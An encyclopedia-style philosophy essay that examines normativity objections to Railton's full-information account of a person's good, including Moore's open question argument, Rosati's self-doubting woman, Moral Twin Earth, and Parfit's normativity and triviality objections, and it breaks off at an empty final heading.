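# Normativity Objections to Naturalistic Accounts of a Person's Good

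## What the naturalist account says a person's good is

A person's good, which philosophers also call well-being or welfare, is whatever makes that person's life go better for them. It differs from moral goodness, since a morally admirable sacrifice can be bad for the person who makes it. Naturalists hold that facts about a person's good are the kind of facts the empirical sciences study, like facts about nutrition or motivation. Non-naturalists hold that some facts about value or reasons are real but cannot be reduced to natural facts.

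Calling something good for a person seems to recommend it to them. Critics who raise normativity objections doubt that a psychological or biological fact could do this by itself, so they argue that naturalism leaves something out. Many of them attack the version of naturalism in Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986), on which a person's good is, roughly, what they would want for their actual self if they had full information and reasoned without fault.

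### From actual wants to objectified interests

The account starts from a person's actual wants, conscious or not. Railton compares wanting to tasting. Sugar tastes sweet to someone because of what sugar is like, how the taster is built and the surrounding conditions. A thing likewise attracts a person because of facts about the thing, the person and the setting. Sweetness and being wanted are both secondary qualities, which a thing has through the responses it produces. Railton calls the underlying facts that explain the response the "reduction basis".

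Actual wants are a poor guide to a person's good, since they often rest on ignorance or confusion. Railton therefore imagines a fully informed version of the person. The actual person, A, has ordinary gaps in knowledge and lapses of reasoning. The informed counterpart, A+, has complete knowledge of A's body, psychology, history and circumstances, and of the laws of nature that bear on them. A+ can also imagine all this vividly and has faultless instrumental reasoning, which is reasoning about what means will serve one's ends. The change from A to A+ is called the idealization. It adds no moral insight or better taste, because the account would then be circular, explaining a person's good by means of a prior notion of good judgment.

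Railton then asks what A+ would want A to want, or more generally to seek, if A+ were to find himself in A's actual condition and circumstances, not what A+ wants for himself. The answer gives A's objectified interest.

The two questions can have different answers because the idealization changes the person. A+ has complete information and presumably wants no more, while A lacks much of it and may have a lot to gain by learning. If a person's good were whatever the informed counterpart wanted for itself, it would be hard to see how learning could be good for anyone. Railton admits that A+ may be psychologically unable to set aside the desires that come with being A+, even when imagining life in A's place. He treats this as a measurement problem, like a survey that changes the preferences it samples. He thinks the problem calls for caution in saying what a person's interests are, but doesn't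 show that a person has no interests.

His example is Lonnie, a traveller in a foreign country who feels miserable. Lonnie wants to settle his stomach and craves something familiar, a glass of milk. He is homesick, but he is also dehydrated, which travellers often cannot tell by introspection. Milk is hard to digest and would make both his stomach and his dehydration worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this. He also knows that plenty of clear fluid would soon improve Lonnie's condition and even help with the homesickness, that Lonnie would find it distasteful, and what will happen if the dehydration continues. Knowing all this, Lonnie-Plus might well want that, if he were in Lonnie's place, he would want clear fluids rather than milk, or at least act as if he did.

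The definition that Railton builds on this is short:

*A thing, X, is non-morally good for A exactly when it would satisfy one of A's objective interests.*

"Non-morally" distinguishes what is good for A from what is morally good. "Objective interest" is easy to confuse with "objectified interest". Lonnie's objectified interest is a fact about what his counterpart would want for him. His objective interest is one he already has because of the reduction basis, which in his case includes the state of his body, his existing tastes and his capacity to acquire new ones, the effects of various drinks, and the drinks he can get.

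A+ ranks the options, so A's actual wants can be closer to or further from what is best for A. Something is *a* good for A if an interest counts in its favour, and *the* good for A if A+ would favour it on balance, though options may tie. The basis for the interest must also exist at the time in question, so a thing can be good for someone one year and not the next. X is intrinsically good for A when it is in A's objective interest without reference to any further interest of A's. Clear fluids would not be intrinsically good for Lonnie, since their value to him depends on their helping him recover.

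The definition does not limit what may turn out to be good for somebody. Railton accepts that some people might have objective interests in things that others find repulsive. He would rather call such things morally bad or aesthetically worthless than rule out by definition that they could be good for anyone.

### What makes the claim true

Railton holds that the reduction basis, the facts about Lonnie and his situation, is the "truth-maker" for the claim that clear fluids are good for him. Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them because of those facts. The definition is easily misread as saying that clear fluids are good for Lonnie *because* Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink them.

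Railton illustrates this order of explanation by comparing it to probability. A person may assign any subjective probability to a sample of uranium decaying at a certain rate. Suppose that if they knew all the relevant physics and the initial conditions, their rational degree of belief would be one fifth. That figure is an objectified subjective probability, and it corresponds to the objectified interest. Physical facts, together with the laws of quantum mechanics, give the event an objective probability of one fifth. This objective probability explains why a fully informed person would settle on one fifth, and the laws of physics, rather than that person's belief, explain why the probability has that value.

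On this picture, A+ works like an ideal instrument. Thornton reads Railton the same way in a review of *Facts, Values, and Norms*, the collection in which Railton reprinted the paper. On Thornton's reading, dispositional facts about the actual subject make the claim about the counterpart true, and realism about value is realism about those facts. Railton also sketches how the account might do without A+. If there were a general theory of how desires vary with beliefs, that theory and the facts about A would together yield A's objectified interests with no essential mention of an imaginary person.

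Critics do not always keep to this order of explanation. *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value* (Zhuang 2025) takes the account to say that A has a reason to act because the idealized A wants A to act. In one of Zhuang's cases, David is miserable abroad and does not know about a music festival near his apartment. Suppose that with full information he would be a fan of music. Zhuang objects that this gives the actual David, who may feel nothing for music now, no reason to go. Railton's order of explanation provides an answer. If David as he is would come to love the music on hearing it, that disposition is a present fact about him and belongs to the reduction basis. If he would be bored, the fully informed David knows that too and has less cause to want him to go.

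The comparison with uranium is imperfect. Physicists can describe what fixes a decay rate without mentioning anyone's beliefs. The facts about Lonnie's gut, his palate and the local shops are varied, and they count together as *his interest* because of how a fully informed Lonnie would respond to them. The counterpart's wanting does not make the claim about Lonnie's interest true, but it does select which facts count. Critics can therefore accept Railton's order of explanation and still ask what is special about facts selected in that way.

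### Concepts, properties and reduction

A concept is a way of thinking about something, while a property is a feature that things have whether or not anyone thinks of it in that way. Two concepts can pick out one property. People had the concept of water long before they had the concept of H2O. Chemists had to discover that water is H2O, and a person could doubt it without misunderstanding either term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006) gives the standard view that "H2O" is not the definition of "water".

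To reduce one property to another is partly to claim that they are identical. Heathwood (2013), in *Reductionism in Ethics*, points out that identity is not enough, because it runs in both directions. If water is H2O, then H2O is water, but a reduction is supposed to explain one thing in terms of the other and not the reverse. Philosophers have not agreed on what else a reduction requires. Heathwood also separates two ways in which the identity might hold. It might be true by meaning, like the claim that a triangle is a three-sided polygon, and then thought alone could establish it. Or it might be like the identity of water and H2O, which only empirical inquiry could establish.

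Railton's proposal does not fit neatly into either group. He calls it a reforming definition because it recommends a use of "good for A" that would keep the term's central evaluative roles and make it suitable for empirical theory. He does not claim to report what speakers already mean, and he says only that such properties may be reducible to natural ones.

A successful reduction would not show that a person's good is unreal. In *Facts, Values, and Norms*, Railton (2003) uses the example of chemical valence, an atom's capacity to combine with others. Physicists can explain valence by the structure of the atom, and nobody concludes that valence is unreal or that chemists should stop using it in explanations. If anything, the reduction makes those explanations more secure.

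The notion of a person's good must likewise be justified by what it explains. Railton gives the small-scale example of Tad, a traveller in the same condition as Lonnie who happens to want clear fluids, drinks them and feels better. Both men act on their wants, but only Tad's wants match his interests, and this explains why only he improves. the *belief* that one's wants match one's interests would not explain the difference, since Lonnie could be sure about the milk and still feel worse after drinking it. Interests may also shape wants over time. In a sequel, Lonnie drinks the milk, feels dreadful, then buys some lukewarm 7-Up because the sign looks familiar. He recovers, and over several trips he acquires a taste for clear drinks when ill, perhaps without understanding why. Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism and stresses that it is unreliable, since a person can go a whole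 life without adjusting their wants to some of their most basic interests.

Observation could count against these causal claims, which is why Railton calls the account naturalistic. *Naturalism and Prescriptivity* (Railton 1989) describes naturalism as a stance about method and leaves it to inquiry to discover which properties are natural. This standard is looser than the one some naturalists use.

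### What "normative force" can mean

Railton turns from actual to idealized wants because he thinks actual wants have too little normative force to capture the idea of desirability. His critics make the same objection to idealized wants. "Normative force" can mean several things, and an argument that succeeds on one meaning may fail on the others.

Normativity can mean *motivational force*, a fact's tendency to move someone who accepts it, or *normative authority*, a fact's standing as something a person has reason to heed, whether or not it moves them. *Reasons and motivation* (Parfit, 1997) shows that each can occur without the other. A man jumps into a canal because of a mistaken belief. The belief moves him, but he has no good reason to jump. If he also fails to notice that the canal is frozen, the ice gives him a reason not to jump but has no influence on him.

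Rules of every sort tell people what to do, including those of board games and social clubs, so authority must involve something more. In *Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, McPherson and Plunkett (2024) write that most philosophers are interested in the kind of normativity that would determine what a person "really and truly" should do, and they note that some philosophers deny it exists. Critics who complain that naturalists have left out the normative usually mean this kind.

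Finally, "normative force" can mean the power to settle the *deliberative question* of what to do. Hambly (2025), in *Practical Deliberation is Normative*, describes deliberation about action as aiming to settle that question, which people do by deciding, that is, by forming an intention. A belief, even a true belief about reasons, is not yet an intention. Clarke-Doane (2026), in *Comments on Williamson's Good as Usual*, concludes that knowing what we ought to do does not settle what to do. Gibbard finds it hard to see a difference between working out what we ought to do and working out what to do. If someone said they had done the first, all things considered, and had also done the second, most listeners would struggle to see what the second claim added.

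Suppose that a doctor explains the dehydration to Lonnie and he reaches for the milk anyway. The facts about his condition have not motivated him, but they may still give him a reason to put the glass down. Even if he agrees that they do, he still has to decide what to drink. Railton starts from motivation when he explains the hold that a person's good has on them. In a passage that Fanciullo quotes in *Alienation, Engagement, and Welfare*, Railton calls it "an intolerably alienated conception" of someone's good to suppose that it might wholly fail to engage them.

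The open-question objection is that a person can accept and fully understand that A+ would want A to seek X, yet still sensibly wonder whether X is good for A. Those who ask "so what?" can accept the definition but ask why A, who is not A+, should care about what it picks out. Error theorists hold that judgments about a person's good aim at truth but are all false, because they ascribe to things an authority that nothing has.

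## The open question: is what my informed self would want good for me?

G. E. Moore published the open question argument in *Principia Ethica* in 1903. He held that nobody can define "good", because a person can fully understand any proposed definition and still ask whether the thing it describes is good. One definition he considered, that to be good is to be something we desire to desire, resembles Railton's. Moore found it plausible at first sight, but a person who knows that they desire to desire something can still sensibly ask whether it is good to do so. By contrast, someone who asks whether an unmarried man is a bachelor has failed to understand the words.

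In *'Good' On Twin Earth*, Sayre-McCord (1997) reconstructs Moore's argument about goodness itself. "Good" must express a complex concept, a simple concept or no concept at all. If the concept were complex, some definition would list its parts and close the question. If there were no concept, people would not understand the question. Moore concluded that the concept is simple, and because the question stays open for every natural property, he took the property behind it to be non-natural. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moore's Moral Philosophy*, he thought that people know the basic truths about this property by direct insight, without inference.

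Moore aimed the argument at "good", and Railton notes that Moore considered "good for so-and-so" inherently confused as a basic category. Moore reasoned that even if a pleasure belongs to one person, its goodness does not. On his view, if it is good that I have something, then it is simply good, and everyone has as much reason as I do to want me to have it. Later philosophers have made sense of the phrase. Darwall (2025), in *Normativity in Contemporary (and the History of) Ethics*, proposes that if welfare is a normative concept, it is the concept of what one ought to desire for a person for that person's own sake. On that reading, Moore's question easily applies to a person's good as well, since someone can know what A+ would want for A and ask whether a person who cares about A ought to want it too.

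Brooks (2019), in *General Arguments against Ethical Naturalism*, sets out Moore's argument in numbered premises. Applied to the informed counterpart, it runs as follows:

1. A person who fully understands the words can accept that A+ would want A to seek X and still sensibly ask whether X is good for A.
2. If "good for A" meant "what A+ would want A to seek", nobody who fully understood the words could sensibly ask this.
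3. So the two expressions differ in meaning and express different concepts.
4. Expressions for different concepts pick out different properties.
5. So being good for A is a different property from being what A+ would want A to seek.

### From an open question to two concepts

William Frankena, an American philosopher, objected in 1939 that Moore begs the question. If "good for A" did mean what A+ would want A to seek, the question would be closed, and anyone who thought it open would be mistaken. Moore therefore can't show that the definition is false by assuming that the question is open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral naturalism gives a reply that weakens premise 1 to the claim that the question *seems* open to people who use the words competently. This is still some evidence that the definition has missed something.

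How much evidence this openness provides depends on how obvious a correct definition has to be. Michael Smith points out that Moore's reasoning would count against every informative analysis of any concept, since an analysis that tells people something new is also one they can doubt. He explains that mastering a concept means knowing how to use it. To state an analysis, a person must put that skill into words, which can take a lot of work. A child who never confuses circles with ovals may still have to think before agreeing that every point on a circle is equally far from its centre. Railton similarly allows that an analysis of "good" might come to look incontestable once people had fully absorbed it.

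Unlike the child's doubt, which goes away with a little thought, doubts about A+ have lasted for decades among philosophers who know the definition well. A defender could answer that nobody has properly tested the definition, because nobody can imagine having complete information about a life. People who try to imagine A+ probably imagine someone like themselves who knows more facts, and such an adviser can certainly be wrong about what is good for a person. This may partly explain why the question seems open. It is less likely to explain doubts about the character that A+ shares with A, because more facts would not obviously remove those doubts.

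Railton's position doesn't depend on the outcome, because he offers a reforming definition. He can accept steps 1 to 3 and agree that "good for A" and "what A+ would want A to seek" are different concepts.

### From two concepts to two properties

Most naturalists reject premise 4, the assumption that two terms pick out the same property only if they mean the same thing. David Brink calls this the "semantic test for properties" and thinks it is false. Water and H2O are the standard counterexample. Sayre-McCord adds that having a certain temperature is having a certain mean kinetic energy, though the two expressions are not synonyms. He makes the same point about names with Lois Lane, who had good evidence that Clark Kent was not Superman but learned that he was. Philosophers call such identities *a posteriori*, meaning that people can establish them only through experience. If being good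 for A is identical in this way to being what A+ would want for A, the question will still seem open to everyone who understands it.

This reply relies on a theory of how words refer to things. Moore assumed that a word picks out whatever fits the concept speakers associate with it. In the early 1970s, Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued that names and words for natural kinds work differently. Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the clear liquid in the rivers has a chemical structure other than H2O. Its inhabitants call the liquid "water" and describe it just as we describe ours. But their word refers to their liquid and ours refers to H2O, because each word refers to the kind of stuff its speakers have been dealing with.

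Some naturalists treat "good" in the same way, as a word for whatever natural property causally regulates its use. Railton's story of Lonnie's acquired taste for clear drinks suggests how this might work for "good for". People who repeatedly find that certain choices leave them better off will tend to call those choices good for them. Their use of the phrase would gradually come to follow their objective interests, even if they had never heard of an informed counterpart.

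All this shows only that the identity is possible. Chemists had evidence that water is H2O, and they mostly agreed about what kind of evidence would settle the matter. Anyone who identifies a person's good with what A+ would want for them has to say what would count as comparable evidence for that identity.

### A woman who doubts her own character

Even without premise 4, an open question can reveal a fault in a definition. People who keep doubting a definition may have noticed that it leaves out something central to the concept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Railton himself grants Moore's questions a "significant critical function" in *Naturalism and Prescriptivity*. Connie Rosati used the question against Railton in this way in *Naturalism, Normativity, and the Open Question Argument* (*Noûs*, 1995).

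*In Defense of Naturalism* (2016), a reply to Rosati, sets out her argument. She agrees with the naturalists that something is good for a person only if it can motivate them under suitable conditions and suits that particular person. Railton tries to meet both requirements in purely descriptive terms. Rosati objects that a person may doubt the motives behind the advice of A+, their informed self.

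Her example is a woman who worries that she lives too cautiously. The woman likes order, dislikes how much she likes it, and admires the spontaneity of her friend Madelyn. She wonders whether she is missing important things and should try to change, perhaps through therapy. Even if she learns what a fully informed and rational version of herself (A+) would want for her, she can still wonder whether what someone *like her* would want is good for her. More information may not help, since A+ may well have the same love of order, and instrumental reasoning is not a way to evaluate ends.

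Rosati describes people as self-inventors, who reflect on their desires and traits and decide which to keep. She says that an account that identifies a person with their present motives gives those motives "a normative authority that they lack". She allows that a person's good may sometimes be indeterminate and that several options may be equally acceptable. The woman's doubt, by contrast, is about whether the right standard has been applied to her options.

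*In Defense of Naturalism* replies that full information includes knowing how things would go if the woman changed and what a less rigid person would advise. With this knowledge, A+ could recommend therapy despite sharing her temperament. The woman also needs some standing concern by which to judge her love of order, such as a concern for her own happiness, and A+ will share it. Rosati's answer is that people care about what sort of happy person to be as well as about being happy. The paper also suggests that full rationality might require certain desires. That might close the question, but it would mean giving up Railton's restriction to instrumental reasoning.

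Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, makes a simpler suggestion. Personal ideals are part of a person's motivational system, so the woman's admiration for Madelyn is among the attitudes that A+ starts with. This seems right, and it means that A+ need not side with the love of order. But A+ now has to weigh an old and powerful liking against a newer ideal. If A+ goes by the strength of each desire, the love of order may well prevail, and the woman was asking whether it should. If A+ gives the ideal extra weight because it is an ideal, then the idealization includes a standard that is neither information nor instrumental reasoning. A naturalist might try to draw that standard from psychology, for instance by counting only the desires that a person identifies with. The woman could ask her question about those too, though with less reason, since she would be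 doubting desires that she endorses.

Rosati made a separate argument in *Ethics* the same year. According to a review by Norlin (1995), it starts from the claim that a person's good must connect with what they care about.

### Why the question stays open

*Toward fin de siecle ethics*, which Railton co-wrote (Darwall, Gibbard and Railton 1992), gives a well-known explanation of Moore's lasting appeal, tracing it to a link between calling something good and being guided in action. For any natural property, it seems possible to imagine clear-headed beings who recognize that something has the property but find no reason or motive in that fact to do anything. Every actual human being might find the property compelling, but its meaning alone would not guarantee this. So we can always ask whether a thing with that property is good. In the case of A+, the imagined person accepts everything said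 about what their informed counterpart would want for them but finds no reason or motive in it to act.

Darwall recalls that the three authors named noncognitivism as the view that really benefits from Moore's argument. Noncognitivists hold that calling something good expresses an attitude or a plan rather than describing a property. They can easily explain why the question stays open. Believing that A+ would want A to drink clear fluids is a different state of mind from favouring the drink for A, so someone who believes it can always wonder whether to favour the drink. Darwall also notes that Moore used the same argument against supernatural definitions, such as "good is what God loves". If it is also an open question whether what God loves is good, the openness can't be due to a defect peculiar to natural properties.

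The 1992 explanation mentions both reasons and motives, and it matters which the imagined beings lack. A severely depressed person may say, sincerely and without confusion, that getting out of bed would be good for them and that they have no wish to do it. If so, judging that something is good for oneself doesn't guarantee motivation, so a lack of guaranteed motivation can't be what distinguishes a judgment about A+ from a judgment about one's own good. The explanation does better if the beings see no *reason* to act, because what is missing is then normative authority. But a naturalist may doubt that someone who sees no reason to heed their counterpart's wishes is thinking clearly, and the critic can't settle that dispute just by picturing such a person.

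Darwall (2003), in *Moore, Normativity, and Intrinsic Value*, traces the openness of the question to practical reasoning, which he compares with reasoning about what to believe. A thinker can't coherently ask whether the truth has any bearing on what they should believe. Action has no counterpart to truth, and an agent can ask whether to pursue any goal described in non-normative terms. Darwall attributes this to a freedom found only in practical reasoning, which Kant called autonomy, and concludes that reasons for action can come only from within the reasoning of a free rational agent.

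Rosati's *Agency and the Open Question Argument* (2003), in the same volume of *Ethics*, also appeals to the nature of agents to explain why the question stays open. People who direct their own lives can step back from any desire or trait and ask whether to let it guide them. The orderly woman does this with her love of order, and she can do it again with whatever her informed self recommends. This puts Rosati close to philosophers such as Christine Korsgaard and David Velleman, who look for the source of normative authority in what it takes to be an agent.

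If the question stays open because of a capacity that human beings have, it would stay open even if Railton had correctly identified a person's good, so its openness would be weak evidence that he is wrong. But on Rosati's and Darwall's explanations, an account of a person's good must also leave the person free to question it and explain why, after questioning it, they might have reason to accept it.

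### Two communities with different idealizations

In the early 1990s Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons revised the open question so that the comparison with water would not answer it. They imagined Moral Twin Earth, whose people use "good" much as we do, to recommend actions and direct praise and blame. One natural property, say pleasure, governs our use of the word, and another, say being something that people desire to desire, governs theirs. If "good" worked like "water", the two words would refer to different properties, and a dispute between us and them about what is good would be a misunderstanding. Most people who consider the case think the two sides really disagree.

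The experiment carries over to "good for". Suppose that one community's use of the phrase follows Railton's idealization, while another's follows what people would want for their actual selves after living for some years with each of the temperaments open to them. Both communities use the phrase to advise friends, bring up children and make choices for the sick. Suppose also that the two idealizations give different results for the orderly woman, so the first community tells her that it would be good for her to stay as she is, and the second tells her that it would be good for her to change. If in each community "good for" simply refers to the property that regulates its use there, both groups are right and neither has contradicted the other. But the woman, who has to choose, would surely think she had received conflicting advice.

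Horgan and Timmons pose a new version of the open question. Once people know that H2O regulates their use of "water", they treat the question of whether H2O is water as closed. But someone could learn that their community's use of "good for" tracks what people's informed selves would want and still ask whether those things are good for people. They might suspect that the whole community has been following the wrong standard.

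Sayre-McCord accepts the intuition about disagreement but rejects the conclusion. In his view "good", like "water", refers to the kind of thing that regulates its use. But while people defer to the best science about which samples of liquid belong together, they defer to the best *normative* theory about which good things do, and that theory may group things that science would classify separately. On this view, the two communities' phrases have the same reference if both communities are responding, however imperfectly, to what is in fact good for people. At least one community then has a mistaken theory of it. If the second community's usage had no suitable connection to people's good, Sayre-McCord would say that its members were talking about something else. They would still be in conflict with us over how to live, but the conflict would be one of attitude.

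He also finds the revised question misleading. The claim that words like "water" refer to what causally regulates their use is a hypothesis about language. Ordinary speakers may be competent without knowing whether it is true, so they need not treat any question as closed because of it. Richard Boyd, the naturalist whom Horgan and Timmons mainly had in mind, has argued similarly. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a word's reference may depend on how its use contributes to people's successes, and that the people themselves may misunderstand this. Brooks argues more broadly that Moral Twin Earth is a problem for every major theory of ethics, and that people may disagree even when what they say is logically consistent.

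Sayre-McCord's reply seems to me to keep naturalism possible at some cost to its appeal.

On this reply, people might still discover that a person's good is identical to what A+ would want, but not through chemistry and psychology alone. Someone must first argue, within a theory of how to live, that the right idealization is full information rather than years spent with other temperaments. Railton wanted to justify the notion of a person's good partly by what it explains, such as why Tad recovers and Lonnie does not. On Sayre-McCord's view, such explanatory success is relevant only once the theory has independent normative support.

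### What an open question can show

If a question stays open after careful reflection, that is fairly good evidence that it involves two different concepts, and Railton can accept this. It doesn't follow that the concepts refer to different properties. To show that, critics need a further premise, either about how "good for" comes to refer, as in Moral Twin Earth, or about the nature of normative facts, as in Parfit's claim that a natural fact could not be a normative one.

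The question of authority is harder for Railton to set aside, but it is no easier for Moore. Suppose drinking clear fluids had the simple non-natural property that Moore believed in. Lonnie could accept this and still ask why he should care which drinks have it. Moore can reply that the property just is goodness, but a naturalist can say the same about what Lonnie-Plus would want. Clarke-Doane raises a recent version of the question, about what to do, against both naturalist and non-naturalist realists.

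Naturalists therefore have no special reason to worry about the open question, but they do have to explain the authority of the informed self's wants. Railton's explanation has to cover the orderly woman as well as Lonnie. Lonnie lacks facts about his own body, so it is easy to see why he should listen to someone who has them. The woman may lack no relevant facts. She already doubts her preferences, and she wants to know why they should decide what is good for her when a better-informed person holds them.

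## Parfit's claim that a natural fact could not be a normative one

For about twenty years Derek Parfit, a leading non-naturalist, argued that no natural fact could be a normative fact. His targets include naturalists like Railton, who allow that "good for A" and "what A+ would want A to seek" may pick out one property, without claiming that the two phrases mean the same thing. Parfit had two main arguments, which are easy to confuse. In the *normativity objection* he argues that our concepts rule out the identity. In the *triviality objection* he supposes that the identity holds, and argues that the claim "what A+ would want for A is good for A" could then tell us nothing substantive.

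Both arguments concern claims about reasons. In *Normativity* (2006), Parfit explains that to call suffering bad is to say that we have reason to prevent or relieve it. His arguments therefore apply to Lonnie's case only if calling clear fluids good for him implies that he has reason to drink them. A naturalist could deny this implication, but would then have to explain why we seem to be recommending the fluids when we call them good for him.

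### Rivers, sonnets and clear fluids

*The World is Not Enough* (Howard and Laskowski 2021) quotes the best-known statement of the normativity objection, from the second volume of Parfit's *On What Matters* (2011). Before modern physics, the concept of heat allowed that heat might turn out to be molecular energy or a special substance, but not a shade of blue or a medieval king. Someone who claimed that rivers were sonnets could not defend the claim by saying that it was not meant as a truth about the meanings of words. Parfit thinks that identities between normative and natural facts are impossible in the same way, though less obviously.

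Parfit would distinguish the fact about what Lonnie has reason to drink from the fact about what Lonnie would want for himself if he knew more. He would say that no discovery about Lonnie's body or mind could show that these are the same fact.

Most commentators disagree with Parfit. Bedke (2020), in *What Normativity Cannot Be*, thinks Parfit's argument fails in much the same way as Moore's. Our concepts do not entail that what Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie is good for him, but this does not show that they exclude the identity. Bedke grants that concepts exclude some identities. Justice could not be the number 4, for example, because a number is the wrong kind of thing. But it does not follow that justice could not be some natural property that all and only just things have.

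David Copp, a naturalist, makes a similar point about rightness, which plainly could not be a rocket or a yellow rose. His own proposal, that right acts conform to standards that enable a society to meet its needs, may be false, but it is not absurd in the way that calling rightness a rocket is. The same goes for Railton's proposal. Like being good for Lonnie, being what Lonnie-Plus would want for him is a feature that drinks can have to a greater or lesser degree, that varies from person to person, and that Lonnie can be wrong about. Patrick Fleming concluded in 2015, in words that Bedke quotes, that the objection has "no argumentative force against reductionism".

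Parfit argued that the comparison with heat fails, and Van Roojen (2017) sets out his argument in a review of *On What Matters, Volume III*. The concept of heat is the concept of the property, whatever it is, that melts solids, turns liquids into gases and causes certain sensations. This description leaves a gap, which physicists filled. We can construct a similar description for Lonnie, "the property, whatever it is, that makes a drink good for him", and perhaps the property of being what Lonnie-Plus would want fills that gap. But then we have learned what *makes* a drink good for Lonnie, not what being good for him *is*.

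Parfit (2017), in *Responses*, uses this distinction against Julia Markovits, whose view of reasons closely resembles Railton's view of a person's good. She holds that a fact counts in favour of an act when it shows how the act would fulfil a desire that the agent has, or would have, after informed and rational deliberation. Parfit replies that the Sun's brightness makes the Moon shine, but being bright is not the same property as making the Moon shine. In his view, Markovits can likewise say that a link to idealized desires makes a fact count in favour of an act, but she can't also say that counting in favour consists in that link.

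The distinction is a good one, but Railton already has a version of it. On his account, the reduction basis, which includes Lonnie's dehydration and the drinks he can get, makes clear fluids good for him. Being good for him is a more general property, which other things could have on other grounds. So Parfit also needs to show that nobody can describe the role of a person's good without normative words. Van Roojen points out that Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit have tried to give this kind of description for moral properties. They remove the moral vocabulary from the description of a role and identify the moral property with whatever property plays that role. According to van Roojen, Parfit's discussion of Jackson does not address this proposal.

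### What Lonnie would learn

In *Responses*, Parfit sets out the triviality objection with the utilitarian claim that we ought to do what would maximize happiness. With Lonnie in place of the utilitarian, it runs:

1. "What Lonnie-Plus would want for Lonnie is good for Lonnie" is a substantive normative claim, which would, if true, state a positive normative fact.
2. If being good for Lonnie were the same property as being what Lonnie-Plus would want for him, the claim could not state such a fact.
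3. So nobody can consistently hold both that the claim is substantive and that the properties are the same.

Parfit directs this claim at what he calls soft naturalism. Laskowski (2015) explains in *Non-Analytical Naturalism and the Nature of Normative Thought* that soft naturalists, among whom Parfit counts Railton, think that all facts are natural but that we still need normative thoughts. Hard naturalists think that we could do without them, since thoughts about natural facts would serve as well.

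The name "triviality objection" is slightly misleading. Parfit says the identity would be far from trivial, because we would learn that there is no *further* property of being good for Lonnie. But he calls this information negative and thinks it could not help anyone decide well.

Tanyi (2006), in *Naturalism and Triviality*, illustrates the objection with an example of everyday reasoning. Joe wants to climb Mount Everest. He reasons that climbing it would satisfy a desire of his, and that having a reason to do something just is its satisfying a desire, so he has a reason to climb. His conclusion restates the fact he began with. The same would be true of Lonnie's conclusion if he used Railton's identity to infer what is good for him from what Lonnie-Plus would want him to drink. Tanyi stresses that the objection applies whether the identity holds by definition or is an empirical discovery.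 It differs from Moore's objection in this respect, so Railton can't answer it just by denying that the two phrases are synonyms.

Railton answers Parfit in "Two Sides of the Meta-Ethical Mountain?", his contribution to *Does Anything Really Matter?*, a volume of essays on Parfit edited by Peter Singer. Sepielli summarizes the answer in a review of the volume. Railton treats some concepts as job descriptions. The job description for heat includes melting solids. The one for "most reason to do" includes a privileged role in practical deliberation and certain paradigm cases to which the concept applies. Two concepts with different job descriptions may pick out one property, and learning that a single property fits both is then informative.

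"Good for" presumably has a job description too, which would include guiding people who choose for themselves or for someone they love, and covering clear cases such as recovering from an illness. Suppose Lonnie learned that what he would want with full information fits this description and that what he now craves does not. He could stop relying on his craving and ask a doctor, so this information does not seem merely negative.

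In reply to arguments of this kind, Parfit agrees that it would be important to learn which property makes things count in favour of acts. But he classes a claim about this as non-reductive, because it treats counting in favour as a further property and does not identify the two. This reply works if the property's job is to *make* drinks good for people, but less well if its job is the one Railton describes, since it seems a natural property could play a part in deliberation and fit familiar cases.

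Laskowski finds a different gap in the argument. Parfit assumes that we could need normative thoughts only because they are about properties we cannot think about in any other way. But such thoughts may have another use. On a view Laskowski takes from Jon Tresan, to think that stealing is wrong may be to believe that it fails to maximize happiness and to want to avoid acts that fail to do so. Such a thought can help us decide whether to steal. Lonnie's thought that milk is bad for him might similarly combine a belief about Lonnie-Plus with a wish to follow his advice. Laskowski concedes that this reply does not help naturalists who think normative thoughts are only beliefs.

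Nine years earlier, Tanyi had questioned proposals that add a non-descriptive element in this way. If a judgment is normative because it represents a natural fact, the added element seems to contribute nothing normative. This is a fair worry about authority, since Lonnie's wish to follow the advice shows only that it moves him. But it doesn't save the triviality objection, because Laskowski only has to show that normative thoughts do something that purely natural ones do not.

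Tanyi prefers another of Railton's ideas, which Railton illustrates with chemical valence, that some reductions vindicate what they reduce. In other cases, such as phlogiston and vital force, the better explanation left nothing for the old words to refer to. Tanyi finds two tests in Railton's work for telling these cases apart. The reduced notion must keep the central functions of the original, and the naturalist must show why we should deliberate and act in accordance with the property that the reduction uncovers. So on Tanyi's view the objection does not refute naturalism, but it threatens any reduction that fails these tests. Railton's account does fairly well on the first test, at least for cases like Lonnie's, and the second test repeats the demand for authority.

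Sepielli reports that most philosophers in the field reject the triviality objection, and agrees with them, but regrets that nobody in Singer's volume tried to make Parfit's standard look attractive. The idea that a substantive claim should add something to the world, instead of dividing up what was already there, has some appeal. But Parfit's own view has some difficulty meeting that standard, as his exchange with Railton showed.

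### How far Parfit and Railton came to agree

Parfit believed in irreducibly normative properties but called them "non-ontological". He did not think of them as ingredients of the world in the way that mass and heat are. In his essay, Railton asked why a naturalist could not then accept them too, as "mere shadows of predicates". If it is true that clear fluids are good for Lonnie, we can also say that they have the property of being good for him, without adding anything to the world.

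Parfit took this up in the third volume of *On What Matters* (2017), where he distinguishes two senses of "property". In *Responses*, he gives the example of being the only even prime number and being the positive square root of 4. These are the same property in one sense, because both necessarily belong to the number 2 and to nothing else, but different properties in a finer sense, because they fit different descriptions. According to van Roojen, Parfit then said that he could accept nearly everything in Railton's case for naturalism except naturalism itself, and invited Railton to recognize normative properties in the finer sense. Railton replied that he did not object to this way of talking, as long as nobody treated the extra "properties" as further things in the world.

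Van Roojen thinks that this lets each of them nearly endorse the other's words without quite settling what moral terms refer to. Bedke reads the exchange as a larger concession, in which Parfit seems willing to grant that normative properties can be natural ones in the robust sense of "property". The normativity objection would then show only that normative and natural *concepts* differ, which Railton never denied. Parfit may not have meant to concede so much, because in *Responses* he still insists that counting in favour of an act could not possibly be the same as a link to idealized desires. But neither Parfit nor Railton thought that Lonnie's good requires anything beyond his body, his mind and his circumstances. They still disagreed about how to describe the truth that clear fluids are good for him.

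### Principles that hold whatever the world is like

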